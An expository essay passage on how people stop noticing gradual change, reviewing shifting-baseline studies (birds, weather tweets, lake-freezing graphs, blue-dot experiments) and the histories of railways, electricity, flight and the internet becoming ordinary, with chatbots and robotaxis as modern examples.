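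The evidence for personal amnesia was much weaker. Of the 199 people who had lived in the region at both dates and seen some change, 37 ranked the birds in exactly the same order for both. Only four of those, or 2% of the 199, also got the present order exactly right, as the definition requires. The rule was strict, since a single pair of birds in the wrong order ruled someone out, but even the 37 make up less than a fifth of the group.

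The study also tested whether a shifted baseline affects what people want. With each extra year of age, the odds of giving the house sparrow a higher conservation priority rose by 3.6%, or nearly threefold over 30 years. This is consistent with the fear that people who never saw sparrows when they were more common won't ask for their numbers to be restored. But the age effect was independent of whether people thought sparrows were declining, so older people may just be fonder of sparrows. The participants had volunteered for a nature survey advertised partly through bird groups, and people with no interest in birds might have answered differently.

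### Six species and no effect

Pauly's original worry was about professionals. To test it, Jones interviewed 44 staff and volunteers across England who manage, monitor or set targets for bird populations. Each estimated the current, maximum and target numbers of six species on a local reserve. If Pauly was right, people with less experience would give lower maximums and targets.

The answers of more and less experienced people did not differ significantly for any of the six species on any of the three measures. Opinions about which species deserved priority did vary with experience in some cases, but only one species showed anything like a shifting baseline, and its baseline seemed to have shifted upwards.

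A null result from 44 people could just mean that the study was too small, so Jones calculated how large the observed differences were and how many participants would be needed to make them statistically significant. She concluded that even if a bigger study detected the syndrome, the effect would be too small to matter much in practice. This is more informative than reporting the lack of significance alone, but her estimate of the effect comes from the same small sample. If the 44 people formed 22 pairs, each average difference would be uncertain by more than 0.4 standard deviations in either direction, so the effect could still be moderate, though the study is good evidence against a large one.

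The two results from the same researchers need not conflict. The public had only memory, while people who manage reserves usually have counts from earlier years. Neither study tested whether this explains the difference, but if it does, written records may protect a profession from the syndrome Pauly saw in his own.

### Applying the idea to technology

Pauly assumes that conditions change and get worse, that people lack a good record of how things used to be, and that the change outlasts a career. Technology does change, but the other assumptions hold only in part for it.

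#### Gains and losses

Each newcomer to a declining fishery starts from a lower point and fails to see the loss. Gains are hidden in the same way when capability is rising, because each newcomer starts from a higher point. If a machine doubles in power during each career, it is 16 times as powerful after four careers, but nobody has seen more than a doubling during their own. Fishers who can't see a loss may let it continue, while people who can't see a gain will mostly underestimate how far things have come and how fast they are moving.

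There is much less evidence for baselines that rise. Soga and Gaston's review included nine measures that pointed in the opposite direction, but most were not statistically significant, though a review of places in decline was unlikely to find many rising baselines. Jones gives a single anecdote from rural Scotland that seems closer to how people respond to technology than any fishery example does. Local people passionately opposed a plan to turn moorland back into woodland, but one generation later they prioritized the woodland and stopped the trees from being harvested.

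The original argument applies more directly to the things technology takes away. Samuel Turvey and colleagues found in 2010 that younger people along the Yangtze were much less likely to recognise the river's dolphin, the baiji, from a photograph, even in rural communities with close ties between generations. A skill such as finding the way with a paper map could be forgotten in the same way once hardly anyone practises it. But people disagree about whether losing that skill is bad, while most agree that losing a dolphin is, and someone who knows exactly what the skill involved may be glad to be rid of it.

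#### Better records

Papworth's first condition, an independently measured change, is much easier to meet for technology than for wildlife. Biologists often interview fishers because nobody counted the fish. Machines are far better documented, in manuals, dated reviews and test results, and many old ones still work, so it is possible to switch on a 1995 computer and see how slow it was. Some past expectations were also published, such as experts' 2017 prediction that robotaxis would need many years to share most streets with human drivers.

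People can only use records to correct their idea of normal if they look at them, though, and there are fewer records of what people could do before they had the machine than of what the machine can do. Test results can show how much better chatbots have become at writing essays, but not how well a typical office worker wrote in 2021.

#### A change that fits inside one life

A fish stock can take longer than a career to collapse, but chatbots have developed over only a few years since 2022, and nearly all the adults who saw the start are still alive. Generational amnesia can apply to children who grow up with the technology and to people who come to it late, but it can't explain why those adults have stopped being amazed. If any amnesia is involved in their case, it must be personal, the kind with the least evidence: four people out of 199 in England and some residents of a Yorkshire village.

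A study from China is closer to the case of technology, because the change was quick and ended in improvement. *Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery* (Gao, zu Ermgassen and colleagues, 2025) covers Qunli New Town in Harbin, where a city district replaced farms and marshes, and restoration projects followed. The river had 79 fish species in the 1970s, 34 in 2000 and 64 by 2020. The researchers interviewed 42 people and analysed 1,018 survey responses, checking the answers against official records.

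How much people knew about the area's earlier state depended on when they had first known the area. Their age made no significant difference. By the study's estimates, someone who first came there ten years later than another person would correctly answer about a fifth fewer questions about that earlier state. For technology, the comparable date is the year of first use. A 60-year-old and a 16-year-old who both first tried a chatbot this year may have much the same baseline.

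Most people in Harbin were right about the direction of change. But some who had been there before the recovery began said only that things had improved, and Gao and colleagues count this as personal amnesia. They use the term more loosely than Papworth did, because someone who reports an improvement doesn't believe that the past was the same as the present.

The people who had known the old district best knew less about the new one. One retired engineer, aged 88, had worked at a pumping plant there but no longer visited. "Why would I," he said. His knowledge of the place was out of date, which is closer to change blindness than to amnesia. Fast-moving technology probably causes a lot of change blindness. Someone who tried a chatbot in 2022, found it unreliable and never went back may still describe it by its old faults, while a daily user may have forgotten those faults. Both are wrong about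 how much has changed, but only the daily user has a shifted baseline.

#### Forgetting, or just expecting something else

Shifting-baseline syndrome, as strictly defined in Papworth's test, involves a mistake about the past. Normalization can happen without that mistake, since the San Franciscans who ignore driverless cars have presumably not forgotten the time before them. The research on tweets about unusual weather can't separate forgetting from changed expectations, because it measures what people remark on, not what they remember.

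Jones's bird questionnaire could be adapted to distinguish personal from generational amnesia. Researchers could list ten tasks, ask people which ones a chatbot could do when they first used one and which it can do today, and compare the answers with dated test results. Daily users who were right about the present but thought the early chatbots could do the same things would be showing personal amnesia. If recent users were right about the present but wrong about 2022, while long-standing users were right about both, that would be generational amnesia, with the year of first use in place of the year of birth. If most people got both lists right and still found the difference unremarkable, forgetting would not explain their reaction.

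## How quickly people stop remarking on gradual change

Most adults who have stopped marvelling at chatbots can remember the time before them, so generational turnover is too slow to explain their change of attitude. One possible explanation is what the geographer Jared Diamond, in *Why Do Some Societies Make Disastrous Decisions?*, calls "creeping normalcy" (also known as creeping normality), a term he credits to politicians. When a situation gets slightly worse every year, each year looks much like the last, and people's idea of normal shifts too. Decades may pass before someone realises how much better things used to be.

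Diamond gives two reasons why gradual change is hard to notice. The first is noise. One summer may be three degrees warmer than the last and the next may be four degrees cooler, so even someone with complete records would need a long time to detect a slow warming. Diamond thinks the medieval Greenlanders had this trouble with a cooling climate and the Maya with a drying one. The second reason is the sliding baseline, which would hide a trend even if every summer were a little warmer than the one before. Longer records help with noise, but they help with the sliding baseline only if people compare the present with them.

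Frogs try to escape from water that heats slowly, although writers usually illustrate the idea with a frog that jumps out of hot water but stays in a slowly heated pot until it dies. Baird (2012) writes in *Why can you boil a frog without it jumping out to safety* that a frog tries to escape once the water is uncomfortably hot, however slowly it warmed, but dies before it can jump if it lands in boiling water. *Boiling frog* traces the experiments to 1869, when the physiologist Friedrich Goltz was looking for the location of the soul. His frogs stayed in slowly heated water only if he had removed their brains, and intact ones tried to get out at 25 °C.

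Some later experimenters reported the opposite, and Cohen (2016), in *Adapting to the Heat*, still describes the urge to escape as much weaker when the water warms very gradually. But *Heat-Induced Hatching* reports more recent work in which the speed of warming did not correlate with the temperature at which young bullfrogs chose to leave, as long as they were well hydrated. These findings don't show whether people behave like the frog in the story.

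### Two billion tweets

Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, looked for the effect in people. They collected 2.18 billion tweets that 12.8 million users posted from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They classified a tweet as about the weather if it contained any word from a list, and checked 6,000 tweets by hand to see how well this worked.

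For each county and each week of the year, the researchers used the average temperature in 1981–1990 as a fixed reference. They calculated how far temperatures in the current week, and in the same week of each of the previous 15 years, differed from that average. They then estimated how these present and past differences affected the number of weather tweets, allowing for rain, humidity, cloud, the number of Twitter users, and regular differences between counties, seasons and years.

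People tweeted more about temperatures that were unusual for the place and season, but the effect depended on recent history. In the coldest quarter of the data, a week 3 °C colder than the reference drew extra comment where such cold was new, but not where the same week had been that cold for more than five years in a row. Comment on hot, humid weather seemed to fade even faster, though this estimate is less precise. The effect became smaller and much less certain when the researchers included drier places.

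The tweets cover less than three years, so the researchers inferred the five-year fading by comparing places and seasons with different climate histories. They could do this because the American climate has changed unevenly. The result therefore describes places rather than individuals, and some of a county's Twitter users in 2016 had presumably lived elsewhere in 2008.

To estimate the baseline, Moore and colleagues looked for the past years whose temperatures made similar temperatures less remarkable now. These turned out to be the years from two to eight years back. The baseline for year y is a weighted average of them:

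B(y) = w₂T(y−2) + w₃T(y−3) + … + w₈T(y−8)

T is that week's temperature in a past year, measured from the fixed reference. The weights w add up to 1, and each reflects how much that year's temperature reduced comment. Temperatures from two to four years earlier counted most.

A baseline like this trails steady warming by a constant amount, as in the model of a moving baseline above. Suppose, for simplicity, that all seven years count equally and each year is 0.05 °C warmer than the last. The baseline is then five years out of date on average, so a typical year seems 0.25 °C warmer than normal. After 80 years the temperature would have risen by 4 °C, but a typical year would still seem only 0.25 °C warmer than normal, a difference that ordinary variation easily hides. Moore and colleagues applied their own weights to 40 simulations of the American climate under high emissions. In 26% of years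 this century, the simulated temperature was below what people would by then consider normal.

### Why silence is poor evidence of adaptation

People might stop mentioning unusual cold because they have bought better coats and it no longer bothers them, or because they have come to expect it but dislike it as much as ever. Either would reduce the number of tweets, so the count alone can't show which has happened.

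Moore and colleagues therefore measured mood separately, by scoring the positive and negative language in tweets that did not mention the weather. Had they included tweets about the weather, people could have seemed happier merely because they complained less about the cold. Mood was worse in unusually cold weeks during cold seasons and in unusually hot weeks when it was already hot and humid. It was still worse after five to ten years of continuous exposure to such temperatures, long after people had stopped commenting on them. The researchers concluded that people's expectations had changed but they had adapted little, which the researchers called a "boiling frog" effect.

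They found no evidence that the bad mood faded, which is weaker than showing that it stayed the same. People may also have adapted in ways their tweets don't reveal, such as getting better at keeping frail relatives alive in a heatwave. Still, the comparison shows that a large population can remark on something less while still feeling its effects. Showing that people have adapted to something therefore requires measuring its effect on them, because they may remark on it less without having adapted.

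The result covers only average temperatures. Flavio Lehner, one of the researchers, stresses in *Tweets show how we normalize a changing climate* (Hosansky, 2019) that severe storms and floods may not come to seem normal as easily. The news media may also have contributed to the decline in remarks. Media organisations posted less than 5% of the tweets, but editors' choices could affect what everyone else talks about.

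How much remarkability affects opinion is also uncertain. In a preliminary analysis, Moore and colleagues found that belief in climate change was related to how unusual a county's recent temperatures were against the moving baseline, even after accounting for the county's total warming. This is only a correlation across counties, but it suggests people's beliefs may depend partly on whether the weather still surprises them.

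### A lake that froze or did not

Grace Liu, then a student at Princeton, learned that the local lake had not frozen over for several years and that residents missed skating on it. *Informing the Boiling Frog*, her team's account, describes how this led them to ask whether a yes-or-no record, such as whether a lake froze each winter, would make people notice a slow trend.

Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025) recruited 799 people online for *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* and analysed the answers of 766. Each person saw one graph about an invented town with cold winters, covering 1939 to 2019. Half saw each year's average winter temperature, and the others saw whether its lake had frozen that year. The researchers made 18 pairs of graphs, matched so that both graphs in a pair had the same correlation with time. A second experiment, with 235 people, used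 records from five real lakes.

| Average rating, from 1 to 10 | Invented town, temperature graph | Invented town, lake graph | Real places, temperature graph | Real places, lake graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact of climate change | 6.6 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 7.8 |
| Change in temperature | 6.6 | 7.3 | 6.6 | 8.0 |
| Change in how often the lake froze | 6.4 | 7.5 | 6.3 | 8.0 |

The difference in perceived impact was 0.40 standard deviations for the invented town, a moderate effect, and 0.49 for the real lakes. Oddly, people who saw only the lake record perceived a larger temperature change than those who saw the temperatures. The difference in perceived impact persisted when the researchers drew a trend line through the temperatures, so it wasn't simply that people had failed to see them rising.

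Liu and colleagues think the lake graphs create an illusion of a sudden turning point. The trend in the invented data was steady throughout, but when the researchers asked another group, 73% of those with a lake graph saw a turning point, against 56% of those with a temperature graph. The lake group also agreed more closely on the year. People who saw a turning point rated the impact of climate change about half a standard deviation higher.

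A statistical model produced a similar error. For each year, it calculated the probability that the data before and after came from two different distributions. For temperatures, these were two bell curves with the same spread but different averages, and for the lake they were two different chances of freezing. The model's estimates were more concentrated on particular years for the lake. A slow rise in temperature can look like ordinary scatter around an average, while a run of ice-free winters looks more like a shift to new conditions.

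The illusion may not be the only cause, since a frozen lake also reminds people of skating and a yes-or-no graph is easier to read. When the researchers relabelled the same graphs "above 29 °F" and "below 29 °F", the less emotional labels reduced the perceived impact where the trend was unclear, but made little difference where it was obvious.

Giving the lake and temperature records the same correlation with time also doesn't give them quite the same underlying trend. If a lake freezes whenever the winter is cold enough, recording only whether it froze discards information about temperature and typically lowers the correlation with time by about a fifth. A lake record with a correlation of 0.47 would then imply a correlation of nearly 0.6 for temperatures, so people who inferred more warming from the lake may have been partly right. The real lakes add another bias, since the researchers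 chose the five whose freezing showed the strongest trends.

More importantly, participants saw 80 years of data at once, in a study that took about two minutes. People living through a change see one winter at a time, without a graph. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and say they don't know whether the effect lasts or whether people would also get used to yes-or-no graphs.

### When blue dots become rare

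People's categories can also change. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which 21 Harvard students saw 1,000 dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, and decided one at a time whether each was blue. For one group, half the dots always came from the blue half of the range. For the other, that share began to fall after 200 dots and eventually reached 6%. By the end, the second group was calling some dots blue that it had earlier called not blue, while the first group's judgements had hardly changed.

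In later experiments, the researchers warned students that blue dots would become rarer, asked them to be consistent, and offered $10 to the five most consistent. The prize made the shift smaller but did not remove it. More complex judgements shifted too. In an experiment with 48 students, the half who saw threatening faces become rare began to classify more neutral faces as threats. Another 84 students acted as an ethics board, and those who saw unethical research proposals become rare rejected more of the ambiguous ones. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant described as a remedy for itching that would actually cause it.

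Albrecht and Spektor's *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* describes a leading explanation, range–frequency theory, in which people judge a thing partly by its rank among the things they have seen recently. A dot exactly in the middle of the color range is bluer than 50% of the dots when half of them come from the blue half of the range. When only 6% do, the same dot is bluer than 94% of them, so it seems blue.

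In a less famous experiment, the one most relevant to normalization, the share of blue dots *rose* from 6% to 50%. Of the 22 students, those who saw the increase became less likely to call an ambiguous dot blue, while a comparison group saw no change in the share. People might similarly stop counting borderline events as alarming if alarming events became more common, but Levari and colleagues tested an increase only with dots, not with threats or unethical proposals. Their main result also implies that when a technology becomes safer, people may start treating smaller faults as dangers. In California, robotaxi complaints rose in a quarter when collisions fell, which would fit this, but the record number of rides may explain the complaints just as well.

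Feedback can reverse the shift. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) repeated the task with 51 people online, reducing the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%. Without feedback, people called more dots blue, as in the earlier experiment. When the program told them after each answer whether they were right, they called fewer dots blue. The researchers suggest that people without feedback notice only that they are answering "blue" less often and compensate, while people with feedback notice that more of their mistakes are false alarms and become stricter. Outside experiments, people seldom get such clear feedback on whether they were right to be alarmed.

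### Product launches and smooth trends

None of these studies concerned a new technology, which often reaches people through a launch on a particular date. Levari and colleagues did compare sudden with gradual change in an experiment with 37 students, reducing the share of blue dots all at once for some and in stages for others. They found no significant difference in how far the two groups' judgments of blue shifted. The eyeblink experiment described earlier suggests that pace can matter, since people who heard a tone grow louder in small steps ended up blinking less than those who heard it at full volume throughout. The pace of change may therefore affect a reflex but not how people apply a category, though both experiments were small and lasted a single session.

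A launch is more like the lake than the thermometer, because a city either has a robotaxi service or doesn't. If Liu and colleagues are right about the illusion, people may remember the launch as the moment everything changed and overlook the improvements before and after it. This could happen whether the technology advances smoothly or in jumps.

The five-year timescale is harder to apply to technology. Late March comes once a year, so people who have had five years of unusual cold in late March have encountered it in only five separate years, whereas someone in San Francisco may see five driverless cars in a morning. People will stop remarking on a common technology much sooner than on a change in the weather if they adjust according to the number of encounters, but not if they adjust according to the time that has passed. The tweets are consistent with both explanations. Katherine Allen's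 twenty minutes in a driverless car support the first, but she is one person, and she was describing fear rather than how much she talked about it.

Researchers could reuse the weather study's design more safely than its numbers. They would need places with different histories with a technology, which is a problem for chatbots because most of the world could try ChatGPT at about the same time. Robotaxis arrive city by city, so researchers could compare cities after one, three and five years of service. But the companies choose those cities, and every launch or crash brings news coverage that gets people talking again. Researchers would also need a separate measure of how the cars affect people, since a passing robotaxi probably affects mood far less than a heatwave does. They could ask pedestrians how safe they feel crossing in front of one, and see whether the answers change as people remark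 on the cars less.

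## How railways, electricity, flight and the internet became ordinary

Most technologies took decades to become ordinary, whereas an experiment with dots lasts about an hour and the weather tweets covered less than three years. The evidence for those decades comes from letters, medical reports, census tables and interviews in people's homes. It is messier than experimental evidence, but unlike the dots and the tweets, it is about technology.

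### Taming a device at home

In 1992 Roger Silverstone, Eric Hirsch and David Morley set out a theory of domestication, which describes how people fit new devices into their everyday routines. Haddon (2011) explains in *Domestication analysis, objects of study, and the centrality of technologies* that the word suggests "taming the wild". People meet an unfamiliar device and either reject it or work out where it belongs in their lives.

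The theory divides this into four parts. Appropriation is how a household acquires the device, including any arguments about money. Objectification means giving it a place in the home, and incorporation means fitting it into the day's routine, as Haddon defines them in *Análisis de la domesticación*, though his 2011 article swaps the two terms. Conversion means using the device to show other people who one is. Haddon's example is teleworkers who display their equipment to visitors because they worry that people will think someone at home isn't really working.

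The four parts don't have to happen in order, and they can start again. Peil and Röser (2023), in *Conceptualizing Re-domestication*, describe an open cycle in which a settled device can lose its role or take on a new one. They cite a study of Danish high-school students who kept using text messages for practical matters and close relationships after newer apps arrived. In another study, Chinese users of WeChat stopped using one of the app's features for a while, then returned to it on their own terms.

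Domestication theory explains how a device becomes routine better than it explains why people stop finding it remarkable. A family can keep a new machine on a shelf, use it at the same time every day and still marvel at it. Haddon also admits that most of the studies focus on the home and include little about what a technology does to people's lives. The theory suits the internet better than railways because people do not bring railways into their homes.

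### Railways

The actress Fanny Kemble rode behind a locomotive on the Liverpool and Manchester line in August 1830, a few weeks before the line opened. She thought no fairy tale was half so wonderful and felt "not the slightest fear". The politician Thomas Creevey travelled five miles at twenty miles an hour, could not stop thinking that the least accident would mean instant death, and came home with a headache. Weber State University's *Industrialized Consciousness* reprints both accounts. First reactions to the railway differed sharply, even between passengers who had much the same experience.

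Early English trains averaged 20 to 30 miles an hour, about three times the speed of a stagecoach. Schivelbusch, in *Railroad Space and Railroad Time*, argues that this upset people's sense of distance, which they had learned from horses and roads. When lines opened from Paris to Rouen and Orléans in 1843, the poet Heinrich Heine wrote of a "tremendous foreboding" and imagined the North Sea breaking against his door. By the winter of 1874–75, the poet Stéphane Mallarmé described Parisians travelling south as calm, self-absorbed people who paid no attention to the landscape.

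Passengers had also learned to look at the landscape differently. A traveller in a coach could study a hedge or a milestone, but when Victor Hugo looked out of a train in 1837, he saw the flowers beside the track turn into streaks of red and white. In Schivelbusch's account, as summarised by Caletrío (2013) in *The Railway Journey*, passengers at first tired themselves by trying to look at nearby things as they had from a coach, and then learned to enjoy the whole landscape as a moving panorama. Many took up reading instead.

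This account relies heavily on writers, who are not a representative sample of passengers. Caletrío thinks the evidence for some of the book's reflections is thin. Litvine (2021), in *The Annihilation of Space*, argues that the idea of railways abolishing distance, a favourite phrase of the period, is unsuitable for a cultural or social history of space. The dates also fit the account poorly. In February 1843, the year of Heine's foreboding, Ralph Waldo Emerson noted in his journal that the towns between Philadelphia and New York made no distinct impression on him, and he recommended a French novel for the trip. If Emerson was already bored, the difference between Heine and Mallarmé may have depended less on the decade than on how often the people each man wrote about had taken a train.

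The passenger figures are better evidence that railway travel became routine. Ville (2004), in *Construction of the rail network in Britain, 1830-1900*, gives these:

| Year | Length of network (km) | Passenger journeys (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1850 | 9,797 | 72.9 |
| 1860 | 14,603 | 153.5 |
| 1870 (network: 1871) | 21,558 | 322.2 |
| 1880 | 26,060 | 596.6 |
| 1890 | 27,827 | 796.3 |
| 1900 | 30,079 | 1,114.6 |

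The UK Parliament's *Plight train* gives a lower figure for 1870, 288 million journeys, but shows the same steep rise. In 1842 a population of about 18.5 million made 24.7 million journeys, a little over one per person. By 1900 there were about 30 per person. After 1870 the network grew by only 40% while journeys more than tripled, so most of the growth came from people using existing lines more.

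Cheap tickets helped make rail travel ordinary. An 1844 Act of Parliament required every route to offer an affordable third-class service, and by 1860 more than 57% of passengers travelled third class. Some demand for travel had also gone unmet before the railways. When the Newcastle and Carlisle Railway opened along its full length in 1838, eleven times as many people travelled by train as had previously gone by coach.

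#### The medical fears, real and invented

Doctors once worried that train travel harmed passengers' health. *Influence of Railway Traveling upon Public Health*, an extract from an 1862 report by a British commission, describes a carriage's jolts as small concussions that might eventually end in paralysis. It also says that rows of telegraph posts tired the eyes and that the noise caused headaches, which one doctor treated by putting cotton wool in his ears. For nausea, the commission suggested a tight bandage around the abdomen or swallowing chloroform.

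The same report describes most passengers as fairly placid, although heads appeared at nearly every window if a train stopped somewhere unusual. One contributor, Dr Forbes Winslow, had tried living by the sea and travelling some fifty miles to work, but the thought of missing the morning train spoiled his sleep and his breakfast. His complaint suggests that by 1862 the train was ordinary enough for its timetable to be the main annoyance.

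*The Railway Accident* (Harrington, 2007) explains that doctors used the term "railway spine" for physical disorders in accident victims who had seemed uninjured. The surgeon John Eric Erichsen attributed such cases to concussion of the spine in 1866 lectures, published as *On Railway and Other Injuries of the Nervous System*. Another surgeon, Herbert Page, argued in 1883 that the cause was nervous shock. An 1892 review of his later book, *Railway Injuries*, reported that his view had won general acceptance. Page was not neutral, however. According to Hektoen International, he worked as a surgeon for two railway companies, and such companies faced claims from injured passengers. Both surgeons were writing about people who had been in crashes, so their dispute is not evidence that ordinary travel at thirty miles an hour made people ill with fear.

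The most famous fear is probably a legend. According to the story, a Bavarian medical board warned in about 1835 that riding on fast trains, or even watching them, could cause a mental disturbance called *delirium furiosum*, and that the state should at least put up fences six feet high. *Expertise Lost* (Joerges, 1994), a partly satirical article, traces the story back through its citations. Historians copied it from one another, Hitler used it in *Mein Kampf* to sneer at experts, and a commemorative volume from the 1980s attributes a similar warning to a barber. A historian voiced doubts as early as 1920. Several researchers searched the Bavarian archives without finding the document, and the transport archive in Nuremberg finally decided that it had never existed.

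Joerges notes that many respectable historians used the report to show that early fears of a technology turn out to be unwarranted. The invented document suited this purpose because its prediction was more absurd than anything in the 1862 report.

### Electricity

Many people first saw electric light in the street, and some hated it. Arc lamps were so harsh that they had to hang 20 to 50 feet above the ground. The Marginalian (2013), drawing on Ernest Freeberg's history *The Age of Edison*, describes women using umbrellas to block the glare and a witness who thought people looked like ghosts.

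Crowds also travelled to see electric light as a show. Many people came to Niagara Falls when engineers first lit it in 1879, and a far more powerful display there in 1907 ran for several weeks, according to the Wellcome Collection. *When Old Technologies Were New* (Marvin, 1988) describes people who imagined beams of light projecting words and pictures onto the clouds, and who thought such spectacles pointed to the future of mass communication. Cinema and television took that role instead, and later generations forgot how exciting the light shows had been. Marvin partly blames the habit of reading history backward, as if people in the past had been gradually finding their way to the present.

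People also feared electric shock, and Thomas Edison's company encouraged that fear. In 1890, New York State carried out the world's first execution by electrocution, of a convicted murderer who needed two charges of current to die. An expert named Otto Moses had warned that if electricity became an instrument of death, women and others would oppose having it in the house. Edison's associates wanted people to react in much that way to the alternating current of his rival George Westinghouse, but not to Edison's own direct current. When the Edison Company wired the White House a year later, President Benjamin Harrison and his wife were so nervous that they asked the staff to work the switches, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census*.

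Electricity took decades to reach most homes. Edison's Pearl Street Station in New York opened in September 1882 with 59 customers. In 1907, 8% of Americans lived in homes with electricity, according to an interview on Pocket. Shmoop's study guide *The 1920s Statistics* gives 35% of homes in 1920 and 68% in 1929. The 1940 census found electric lights in 78.7% of occupied homes. If the share rose evenly during the 1920s, it passed 50% in about 1924, 42 years after Pearl Street opened.

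Fear of shock can hardly explain most of that delay. Only 9% of farms had electricity in 1929, more likely because power companies saw little profit in running miles of wire to a single farmhouse. The historian David Nye, in *Comparing the Electrical and Digital Revolutions* (After the American Century, 2025), points to the work of wiring millions of buildings and building the system to supply them. The Census Bureau estimates that the country had about 1,200 electricians in 1880, and the 1920 census counted 212,964. Households also needed a reason to pay for electricity, and a person interviewed on Pocket thinks radio made people really want it.

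Electricity reached some places much later than others, so it still amazed people there after it had become ordinary elsewhere. Around 1930, many New Yorkers had grown up with it, but a Tennessee farmer quoted in Nye's *Electrifying America* (1990) ranked having electricity at home second only to having the love of God in one's heart.

People stopped noticing the energy itself. A gas or oil lamp has a flame to tend, fuel to handle and soot to clean up, while an electric lamp has only a switch. People notice electricity again when it fails. In a 2012 post on the same blog, Nye compared the blackouts after Hurricane Sandy with the one that darkened the north-eastern United States in 1965. In 1965 the *New York Times* still had enough manual typewriters to write up the news. By 2012 New Yorkers were asking strangers if they could charge their phones. They depended on electricity more than ever,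 though most of them had probably not thought about it the day before.

### Flight

The Wright brothers flew in December 1903, but few people saw an aeroplane until public displays began around 1908. In *The Winged Gospel* (1983), the historian Joseph Corn describes how Americans then began to treat aviation almost as a religion. Crowds watched the early exhibition flights in awe. Enthusiasts predicted that flying would end war and make people more equal, and that families would soon own planes as they owned cars.

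People seriously predicted that family planes would become common, but they never did. American manufacturers sold more than 30,000 light aircraft in 1946, when many expected returning pilots to create a mass market, but only about 7,000 in 1948. Private planes were expensive, hard to fly and useless in bad weather. Flight became ordinary through airline travel, which believers in the family plane had cared about less.

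Airlines had to make flying seem safe. In 1930 Boeing Air Transport began hiring nurses as stewardesses, partly to reassure nervous passengers. Pressurised cabins let planes fly above much of the bad weather, jets shortened trips from the late 1950s, and deregulation in 1978 led to cheaper fares in the United States. About half of American adults had flown at least once by the early 1970s, and more than four in five had by the 2010s.

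Many air passengers now dislike flying. They complain about queues, legroom and baggage fees, and pull down the blind on a view that nobody had seen before the balloon flights of the 1780s. Like phones, air travel shows that people can treat something as normal without enjoying it. Some passengers never stop being afraid, though they are presumably rarer among frequent flyers, since people who are terrified of flying have a good reason to avoid it.

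#### The Moon, nine months later

Spaceflight seems to have lost its audience much faster. About 600 million people watched Apollo 11 land on the Moon in July 1969. In April 1970, the American networks chose not to show a live broadcast from the crew of Apollo 13, who were on their way to what would have been the third landing. An oxygen tank exploded minutes after the broadcast ended, and people around the world started watching again.

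There are simpler explanations for this than habituation followed by dishabituation. Apollo 11 was a first and settled a race with the Soviet Union, so later flights were less newsworthy until a crew was in danger. Public enthusiasm had also been less widespread than people remember. The historian Roger Launius reviewed the opinion polls and found that, except around the time of Apollo 11, most Americans did not think the programme was worth its cost.

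Nor did anyone at home have to adjust to Moon landings. They were television programmes, and a viewer can lose interest in one after a single episode. (Engineers who stop worrying about a launch, as some did before the 1986 Challenger accident, are a different matter from viewers who stop watching.)

### The internet

In 1995 a survey by the organisation that became the Pew Research Center found that 14% of American adults had internet access and 42% had never heard of it. About half were online by 2000, and roughly 95% are now. Early opinions of the internet differed as much as Kemble's and Creevey's about railways. Some writers promised a new kind of democracy, but the astronomer Clifford Stoll wrote in *Newsweek* in 1995 that no online database would replace the daily newspaper.

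Going online used to be a separate activity. People sat at a particular computer, dialled up through a modem and often blocked the telephone while they did it. In 2000 Pew asked people whether they had gone online the previous day. By 2015 it was offering "almost constantly" as an answer, and 21% chose it, rising to 31% in 2021. The Associated Press stopped capitalising "internet" in 2016, a small example of a name changing as the thing it describes becomes ordinary, although style guides also have their own reasons for dropping capitals.

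Peil and Röser describe a study of this change in the home, in which researchers interviewed 25 German couples in 2008, 2011, 2013 and 2016 and asked them to recall when they first got the internet. In 2008 most of the couples kept their internet-connected computer in a separate place, such as a study, a basement or a niche in the hall. They associated computers with work and didn't want one in the living room. This suited couples who went online a few times a week, but as they went online more, they began to complain that they spent their evenings in different rooms.

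By 2011 a slight majority of couples had brought the internet into shared rooms. Some put a computer beside the television, and one couple set up two next to each other in a combined work and dining room. Laptops, tablets and phones then took over from these fixed computers. Most couples were using them around the house by 2013, and by 2016 it was usual to go online in any room, including the bathroom.

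Peil and Röser argue that the couples' wish to be together drove this change, and that the devices only made it possible. They point out that home wifi had been available since 2002 and that some couples already owned laptops in 2008 but hardly ever moved them. This is good evidence that people can own a portable device for years without moving it around. It is weaker evidence that the wish to be together was the main cause, because smartphones and tablets spread during the same years that the couples changed their habits. With 25 couples and no comparison group, the study cannot show what the couples would have done without the new devices.

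The interviews also show, as national figures do not, that a household can be online while one of its members is not. Some of the women had left the internet to their partners and learned to use it only after they separated or the partner died. New parents went online more because they were stuck at home and short of time. In this study, events like these changed people's habits more abruptly than new devices did.

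### Technologies that failed to settle, or became strange again

People were alarmed or amazed by railways, electricity, flight and the internet at first, and then got used to them. But all four succeeded, so they aren't enough to show how people respond to new technologies in general. Six other technologies fit the pattern badly.

| Technology | How ordinary it became | What happened |
|---|---|---|
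| Nuclear power | Routine in France, where it supplies about two-thirds of electricity | Italy closed its last reactors in 1990 and Germany in 2023 |
| Genetically modified (GM) crops | Over 90% of American maize and soybeans | European farmers grow very little |
| Supersonic travel | A luxury for a few passengers | Concorde flew commercially from 1976 to 2003 and had no successor |
| Leaded petrol | Standard almost everywhere for decades | Countries phased it out, ending with Algeria in 2021 |
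| Asbestos | Common in buildings, brakes and ironing boards | Many countries banned it, including Britain in 1999 |
| Smoking indoors | Usual in offices, aircraft and hospitals | Ireland banned it in workplaces, including pubs, in 2004, and many countries followed |

Supersonic flight provided a rare direct test of whether people get used to a nuisance. For six months in 1964, the US government flew supersonic jets over Oklahoma City, up to eight times a day, while researchers interviewed residents about the sonic booms. The share who said they could not learn to live with the booms rose from about a tenth at the start to about a quarter by the end. Residents seem to have become more sensitive to the noise rather than used to it. In 1973, the United States banned civil supersonic flights over land.

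GM food is ordinary in the United States partly because people don't know they are eating it. In a 2013 Rutgers University survey, only 26% of Americans thought they had ever eaten any, although a large share of processed food by then contained GM maize or soya. Americans buy it routinely, but most have no baseline for it, so a label or a scandal could make it seem new to them.

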